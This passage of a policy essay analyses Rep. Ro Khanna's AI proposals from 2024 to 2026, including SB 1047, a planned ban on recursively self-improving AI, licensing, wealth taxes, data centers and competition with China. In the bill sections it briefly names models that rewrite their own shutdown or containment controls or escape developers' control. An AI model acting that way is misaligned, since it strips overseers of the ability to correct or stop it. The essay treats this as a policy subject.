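The laws at risk included some of the kind he had recommended in 2024. In an earlier letter, posted by the Office of Rep. Matsui, California's House Democrats mentioned rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and rules requiring openness about the use of AI to communicate with patients. SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, was also at risk. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to release a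 transparency report with each new frontier model.

Khanna helped defeat SB 1047 and later defended the states' right to pass other AI laws. These positions are formally consistent, since someone can think that a bill is bad and that California is entitled to pass it. Khanna's 2024 statement was about the bill's contents, while Lofgren and Eshoo argued that states should stand aside. Circumstances had also changed. President Biden's executive order on AI safety was in force in 2024, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

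But the veto letter Khanna signed had cited federal work as an alternative to California's bill, and supporters of preemption make much the same argument. Gandhi replied to the letter that if members of Congress dislike a state's rules, they can write better federal ones and override the state then, which still seems right.

By June 2026, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act combined federal rules on catastrophic risk with preemption of state laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained in a statement carried by ArcaMax that it would turn the floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Khanna's plan for a federal agency also raises the question of preemption, since a company with a federal license to release a model would surely argue that California can't forbid the release. Neither his September demands nor the published accounts of his bill settle whether the company or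 the state would win.

### The five demands of September 2026

In early September 2026 an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. The resignation was a large part of why Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began working on a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Khanna responded on September 10 with a post calling the government "asleep and out of touch". In it, Khanna (2026) demanded:

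1. A federal agency for AI, like those for nuclear power and airplanes.
2. Certification before release that a model can be contained, with a kill switch and a rule that it needs human permission to rewrite itself.
3. Legal liability for AI agents acting on the open internet, and compulsory insurance.
4. Criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.
5. Oversight hearings with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

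Khanna opened the post by claiming that Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher" had just resigned and put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent. He did not name the researcher or give a source for the figure. LaCasse describes Coxon only as an Anthropic researcher, so the more senior title may be Khanna's own. His demands don't depend on the exact figure, since a much smaller chance of extinction would still be a reason for strict rules.

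Semafor presented the five points as one of the signs that progressives wanted something stricter than the Senate bill. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went further than Khanna. MeriTalk reported that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules.

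### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his bill on September 28. The details here come from Stan (2026), *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Stan had not seen the bill. Common Dreams also described it as a bill Khanna planned to introduce. No text seems to have appeared since, so it is best to treat the Act as a detailed outline.

The outline starts with a ban on models that recursively self-improve, meaning they improve themselves or build their successors, with each version speeding up development of the next. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

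That agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models. This is the largest change from SB 1047, which relied mostly on lawsuits once harm had happened or was about to. The argument for licenses is that no lawsuit can undo an engineered pandemic. The risks are that a slow or badly informed agency could hold up useful models, and that large companies are better than small ones at getting licenses. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which spares small companies for now. But the law would need a threshold like SB 1047's, rather than a list of names, to cover other companies that later build frontier models.

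A licensing agency would also need people who understand the models. In August 2026 Khanna complained to the Commerce Secretary that the government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had no permanent leader (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). Building a licensing agency would be hard if the government can't fill that job.

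Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. This may be the best part of the plan, because they could see how a lab uses a model in the months before its release. If AI starts to build better AI, it will do so first during that internal use. The auditors under SB 1047 would have visited only once a year, at the developer's expense.

Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would give insurers a reason to study the risks and charge careless companies more. This works for harms that an insurer could afford to pay for, such as a ruined hospital network, but no policy covers the extinction that Khanna is worried about.

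Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. Deploying an AI that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. In 2024, Khanna worried about punishing individual entrepreneurs. The criminal rules would need an exception for safety researchers, who routinely switch off a model's safeguards to test what it can do without them.

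| | SB 1047 (2024) | Human Control Over AI Act (2026 outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | None needed | Federal license to train and to deploy |
| Self-improvement | Developer's safety protocol must address it | Ban until safeguards exist and the agency approves |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Agency sets standards for kill switches |
| Auditors | Yearly, hired by the developer | Resident in each lab, reporting to the agency |
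| Penalties | Mainly civil fines and damages | Criminal penalties for individuals |
| Insurance | No requirement | Compulsory before release |

### Where would self-improvement begin?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. The Center for American Progress noted that one of them has said the work of building successor models is already being automated. The ban's definition of a model that recursively self-improves therefore matters a great deal.

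Suppose a model suggests a change to how a lab trains its next model, writes the code and runs the experiments, and an engineer glances at the results and approves them. If this counts as recursive self-improvement, the Act would outlaw the way frontier labs now work, and its temporary ban would in practice pause much of the industry. If the engineer's approval means it doesn't count, a lab could comply by paying someone to approve every change with little review. Khanna doesn't seem to want either outcome.

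Sanders and Casar have a similar problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. Khanna's version is somewhat easier to defend because the agency could approve particular activities. The definition would then determine when a lab has to ask permission, so a mistake in it would be less drastic. But someone still has to write that definition, and criminal penalties make vagueness more dangerous.

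One sensible threshold is the amount of work AI does without anyone checking it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed by Rep. Whitesides's office, would let federal evaluators request these figures from developers and require the evaluators to test how well a frontier model can do AI research by itself. The bill would only measure the problem, but Khanna's agency would need those measurements before it could sensibly enforce a ban, and would need them soon if the forecasts of rapid progress are right.

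The rest of the ban is much clearer. If a model rewrites its own shutdown controls, logs can record the change and an auditor can find it. Congress could pass that part without first agreeing on how to define self-improvement.

Khanna also wants a global pause on recursive self-improvement and another on artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Both were among five principles for an AI treaty with China that he had set out at an unofficial hearing and recalled in December 2026, IANS reported. The pause on artificial general intelligence has the same problem of definition, because AI already exceeds human capabilities at many things.

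### Why he changed his mind

Khanna cites the danger of AI as his reason. "There's actually a civilizational extinction risk," he told CNBC, and said he wanted the bill to "give voice to the AI safety community". He based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from AI executives. Stan's report and Khanna's September post do not mention SB 1047, so they don't show what he now thinks of the veto letter.

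New evidence explains much of Khanna's change of position. In 2024, the risk of a model escaping its developers' control was mostly theoretical. By September 2026, LaCasse wrote, recent cyber incidents had members of both parties worrying about it. The change was also gradual, which makes it look less like a reaction to one week's headlines. Khanna had raised outside verification of safety standards at a hearing in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, and he was comparing AI to nuclear energy five months before Coxon resigned.

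A preference for federal law is a weaker explanation for Khanna's shift. It would explain why he opposed a California bill and then proposed a national one. But his objections in 2024 were that the rules would be ineffective and bad for innovation, and a federal license is a heavier burden on innovation than anything in SB 1047. He also took two years to outline a federal alternative.

Ambition may also explain Khanna's shift. He is a possible candidate for president in 2028, and a tough line on AI companies brings him closer to the Sanders voters he would need in a primary. This motive is hard to distinguish from sincere concern, because the events that gave people reason to worry about AI also made it popular to say so. His willingness to work with some of the field's most pessimistic researchers suggests that he is sincere, though he may also see a political advantage.

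New evidence can't show that the veto letter was right when Khanna signed it. Wiener argued that California should have safeguards in place before the danger was obvious, since waiting for the science to settle would mean never legislating. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models from January 2026, eight months before Khanna asked for a federal agency.

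## Power over AI: tech companies, data centers and China

Any law like the one Khanna outlined would have to overcome the influence of the companies it would bind, and he thinks their owners already have too much power. He proposes a "tech social contract", which he presented to more than 1,600 students at the Stanford town hall with Sanders and then expanded on in The Nation. He argues that taxpayers helped pay for the research behind the AI industry, and that a few people now hold much of the resulting wealth and use it to gain control of the economy, the media and politics. He concludes that Silicon Valley owes the country something in return.

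### Public money and private fortunes

Federal grants did support Stanford's Digital Library Project, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin worked before they founded Google. Khanna also mentions ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that helped start the boom in neural networks. As he words it, ImageNet helped give birth to Google, but Google is about eleven years older.

The size of the debt this creates is harder to determine. Anyone could use the research, and private investors have since paid for most of the data centers and training runs. Drug companies and farmers also benefit from public research. The history is good evidence against a founder's claim that he built everything himself, but it can't show whether he owes 5 percent of his fortune or just his ordinary taxes.

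Khanna takes his figures on wealth from the economist Gabriel Zucman. In The Nation, he says that about 19 billionaires have $3.3 trillion, equal to 10 percent of what the country produces in a year. In the Fox News version of the speech, Khanna (2026) gives $3.4 trillion and 12.5 percent. The American economy produces roughly $31 trillion a year, so the lower percentage is closer. Either way, he says, the share is nearly three times what the richest Americans held at the peak of the Gilded Age.

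He is less careful about Silicon Valley itself. The Fox News piece counts $18 trillion worth of companies within 50 miles of his district, including Tesla, which moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, and says that a third of "our nation's wealth" originates in his district and the one next to it. But $18 trillion is the companies' stock market value. American households own well over $150 trillion in houses and other assets, and people across the country own shares in these companies through their pensions. The 19 fortunes are much better evidence of concentration.

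### The billionaire tax

Khanna has backed two wealth taxes. A health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed the California one, Proposition 40. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care, which implies about $2 trillion of taxable wealth.

The tax would have applied to billionaires living in California on January 1, 2026, so those who wanted to avoid it had to leave by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley's Congressman Is Taking on AI, Hawking Wealth Tax* (2026) places the day Silicon Valley turned against Khanna in late December 2025. Khanna had repeated Franklin Roosevelt's sarcastic line about rich opponents, that he would miss them very much, after reports that the investor Peter Thiel might leave.

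Some of the objections went beyond self-interest. A founder can be worth $2 billion on paper, in private company shares that nobody is offering to buy, and would owe $100 million in cash under the tax. Other founders hold special shares with many votes each, and critics feared that the state would value their stakes by those votes. Someone who owned 3 percent of a company but controlled 30 percent of the votes would then owe 5 percent of that 30 percent, or 1.5 percent of the company, which is half his stake.

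Khanna replied that he supported the tax "while not taxing voting shares or illiquid gains". If he meant that votes should not count as wealth, that solves the second problem. Taken literally, though, it would exempt most of the fortunes he wants to tax, because ordinary shares carry votes too. Exempting assets that are hard to sell would also give billionaires a good reason to own them.

Governor Newsom objected to the billionaire tax because California's budget depends heavily on income tax from the rich, and a billionaire who leaves stops paying it. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still considered the tax flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Khanna campaigned for the measure with Sanders in Los Angeles in October.

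Voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets. The legislature can't override that ban, so if the union tries again in 2028, as it has said it may, it will also have to persuade voters to repeal the ban. "This election is just the beginning," Khanna said on election night.

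Proposition 42 doesn't affect Khanna's separate federal legislation, which Congress has not passed. Khanna says it would raise $4.7 trillion from billionaires, and he wants another $2 trillion from corporations. The first sum is larger than the 19 fortunes combined, so the tax would have to reach many more people or be collected every year. A national tax addresses the worry about people leaving, since they could not avoid it by moving to Texas. The government would still have to value private companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows such a tax.

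### Does the money buy power?

The 2026 elections gave mixed evidence for Khanna's claim that wealth buys political power. Technology donors backed Ethan Agarwal, a Democratic entrepreneur, against him in the June primary. Agarwal told The Washington Times (2026) that Khanna was neglecting the district for early primary states such as Iowa and New Hampshire and no longer shared its values. Khanna said that "tech lords" had recruited Agarwal and spent $1 million on false attacks, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

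Khanna won 62.3 percent of the vote and Agarwal came fourth with 6.5 percent, according to the June 9 count in the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 17* (2026). Madden (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* that Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, finished sixth for governor in the same primary despite more than $33 million from Silicon Valley donors and political committees. Khanna concluded that "people do not like big money".

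The donors did much better against the billionaire tax, where they outspent its supporters by more than ten to one. One of them was Eric Schmidt, who had backed Khanna's early campaigns. But Newsom and the state teachers' union also opposed the tax, so money wasn't the only cause. The same California voters extended a higher tax on large incomes, and voters in Washington and Colorado supported taxes on incomes over $1 million, which suggests that some people prefer taxing income to taxing assets.

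The donors also had less at stake in Khanna's race than in the tax vote. His seat was worth perhaps $1 million to them, by his own figure, while blocking a $100 billion tax was worth several hundred million. His easy win is therefore weak evidence that billionaires can't buy elections. The defeat of Proposition 40 is somewhat better evidence that they can block a tax on themselves when the vote is close.

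### Antitrust, open platforms and Section 230

A wealth tax would barely change the companies' control over what people read and watch. Antitrust law is one traditional remedy, and Khanna listed it among his priorities in 2024, but none of his seven principles for AI would break up a company or block a merger. He does want to make platforms "open up so Americans can connect freely across them", much as Gmail users can email Outlook users. People could then leave Facebook without losing touch with everyone on it, so Facebook would have to work harder to keep them.

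In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee, on which Khanna did not sit, approved a bill of this kind, the ACCESS Act, along with several others aimed at the largest platforms. The ACCESS Act and the toughest of the others expired in January 2023 without a vote of the full House. Opening platforms also creates a privacy risk that Khanna ought to recognize. Cambridge Analytica got its data because Facebook had let an outside app collect information about its users' friends, so any such law would need strict limits on the data companies share with each other.

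Khanna has taken two positions on Section 230. In the Fox News piece, he proposes ending the protection only for violent content that a platform amplifies. In the Nation essay, less than two months later, he proposes eliminating the section altogether so that government can regulate such content. Under full repeal, sites could be sued over any restaurant review or neighborhood comment, and many would delete whatever might cause trouble. Khanna knows about this risk, having introduced a bill in 2019 to study whether an earlier cut to Section 230, meant to stop sex trafficking, had put sex workers in danger.

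Even full repeal might not stop algorithms from spreading hate, as he wants. Most hateful speech is legal in the United States, so a platform without immunity would usually still win in court. The narrower version has a better chance, since threats and incitement are already illegal. It would also hold platforms responsible for their own decisions to promote content, which is easier to justify than holding them responsible for every post.

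### The Data Center Bill of Rights

Khanna announced a Data Center Bill of Rights on August 6, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights*, 2026). It is a resolution expressing "the sense of the House" that Congress should enact such rights, so adopting it would not require any company or state to do anything.

Several of the ten rights in Khanna's text concern who can block data centers. Communities could reject any proposed data center through an open process. They could also keep data centers out of residential neighborhoods and at least 2,500 feet away from any home, school, hospital, nursing home or childcare center. States could not overrule a county or city that regulates or prohibits data centers, but a state could pause all new ones until it had passed protections for electricity bills, water supplies and local control.

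Households and small businesses would also have a right to no increase in their electricity rates. Data centers would have to use clean, reliable energy and keep within strict limits on noise and air pollution. Operators would tell the local water provider how much water they expected to use, get its written agreement that the supply could support this, and report their use twice a year. Before a data center was approved, residents would get an independent report on its effects on public health, rents and other matters, including the number of jobs expected.

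The remaining rights are about sharing the gains. Companies would sign enforceable agreements to support things like affordable housing, public computing, worker training and permanent technology jobs. They would also pay their fair share of state and local taxes, and governments could take back subsidies from companies that broke the conditions. According to the resolution, towns would want this because even the largest data centers often employ fewer than 150 permanent workers.

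The right to no rate increases would be the hardest to apply. Rates also rise because of fuel prices, storms and old power lines, so someone would have to work out how much of an increase the data center caused. His earlier demand that companies pay their full electricity bills is more practical.

Khanna's office cites a projection that the largest US data centers could directly consume as much as 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. That is less than American public water systems supply in a single day, which is nearly 40 billion gallons. A new data center could still strain the water supply in a dry county, so a local test like the one in the resolution is the right way to handle the problem.

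The 2,500-foot distance comes from fracking, where a grand jury recommended it for wells in 2020. Khanna told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he learned of it from people with gas wells on their land in western Pennsylvania (*A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights' took lessons from Philly*, 2026). He acknowledged that data centers don't pose the same hazards, so the distance is a guess about what neighbors will tolerate.

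That visit was part of a tour of 15 Pennsylvania counties, where data centers came up more than any other issue, and the anger surprised him. He called for a statewide pause and said some of his own constituents would not like it.

This brought him closer to Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction across the country until Congress passes safeguards. In April Khanna had said that he did not support their moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026). The main remaining difference is that his bill would let a town have a data center if it wanted one. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania who promotes data centers, also thinks the local community should choose. But if enough states and towns said no, Khanna's approach would slow the building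 of American AI almost as much as the moratorium, even though he wants America to stay ahead of China.

### Staying ahead of China

Khanna's committee has spent much of 2026 examining how Chinese AI companies keep up with American ones. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

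At a hearing on April 16, Khanna asked whether distillation was the biggest threat. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, records that Kyle Chan of Brookings thought access to computing power was "up there" with it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute warned that the United States could not stop China from stealing the models themselves. Khanna then asked whether national security required a strong AI agency, and Chan agreed that smart regulation was important. Chan is right about security rules, since a law that makes labs guard their models protects both the public and America's lead. This argument doesn't show that all of Khanna's other rules would help.

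Khanna supports chip restrictions but has been less specific than John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. In 2025 Moolenaar proposed selling China only chips slightly better than those it can mass-produce, and holding its total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. Khanna's planned bill would regulate the advanced chips that labs use and call for "targeted export controls", Stan reported. Chan explained in written testimony that controls help only up to a point, because Chinese labs have made up for scarce chips with more efficient designs, such as models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text.

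### The debate with Jensen Huang

On April 9, 2026, Khanna debated at Stanford with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Lee (2026), in *Huang and Khanna*, reported that the discussion was friendly. Huang warned against "premature regulation" and said it would be unfortunate if Americans feared AI so much that they regulated it out of society and industry. Khanna answered that good rules would make American AI the safest and the best at protecting privacy, and that other industries do well under regulation.

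Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but his argument deserves an answer. Early rules rest on guesses about which uses will be harmful, and once a rule exists, some people depend on it and fight to keep it. The benefits lost because of a rule, such as a drug that arrives five years late, are also harder to see than the harms it prevents. His argument is strong against Khanna's requirement for drivers in self-driving trucks and against the token tax, because Congress could wait for better evidence on jobs and still act. It is much weaker against rules on losing control of AI, because by the time there is proof, nobody may be able to fix the problem.

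Khanna's reply about quality is also incomplete. A November report by Republican chairmen, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely. It lists cost, ease of customization and near-best performance as their reasons, but not safety. The report also found no American open model that competes on price and performance. A token tax would make paid American models even more expensive, while a company running a free Chinese model on its own computers might avoid the tax. The tax could therefore help make Chinese models the default, which is what Khanna fears.

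Relations with Huang had soured by the end of the year. Khanna planned to press him over chips allegedly smuggled into China, according to 650 KENI's *Khanna Says He Will Press Huang On AI Chips* (2026). After two House committees interviewed Huang on December 1, Moolenaar called him "very naive" about China, in a statement carried by the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). Khanna went further, saying Nvidia had "turned a blind eye" to smuggling and calling Huang "an example of elite impunity". Khanna's charge needs more proof than Moolenaar's because it implies that Nvidia knew about the smuggling and did nothing.

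### Can America compete and hold back?

In September Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American labs in slowing development until safeguards caught up. None replied by his September 22 deadline. He wrote again to ask about their plans for self-improving AI, their kill switches and testing, and whether they would accept independent inspections, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). The same letters accused the companies of involvement in human rights abuses and of helping China's military, which was unlikely to encourage a reply. He told them that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty, though each refusal also makes it harder to believe that Chinese labs would comply with one.

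To guard against cheating, Khanna wants American and Chinese scientists to develop ways of verifying an agreement. He also wants American intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese labs and assess how well Xi Jinping understands the dangers.

At the unofficial hearing in early December, he said the risks "could not be greater" whether America wins or loses. If it loses, he expects Chinese surveillance to spread and cyberattacks to cripple American infrastructure. If it wins by racing ahead without rules, he expects millions to lose their livelihoods and terrorists or other groups to get help making biological weapons. IANS reported that he wanted both countries to act quickly to prevent automated cyberattacks, restrict access to advanced biology models, and stop artificial general intelligence, which he thinks could arrive by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029.

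The first two are realistic because each country would gain even if the other did nothing. China doesn't want its power grid to fail or its citizens to catch an engineered disease. But a country that stopped pursuing artificial general intelligence alone might let its rival develop it first.

In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind. If a federal license took longer than that, America could lose its lead while waiting for approval. Khanna also says that America can regulate and tax AI only if the best AI is American, so by his reasoning, a rule that caused America to lose its lead would also end its ability to regulate AI.

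Some arguments favor Khanna. If Chinese labs learn partly by copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and better security and tighter chip controls would slow them further. A lead is also worth less if Khanna is right that the story "won't end well" whoever gets artificial general intelligence first. America could then compete hard on ordinary products while trying to stop both countries from building the dangerous ones. That position is consistent, but it needs a treaty, and Khanna says that a comprehensive one won't come soon with Trump in the White House and that the world can't wait two years. He has not said whether his ban on self-improving AI should bind American labs in the meantime if China refuses to adopt one.
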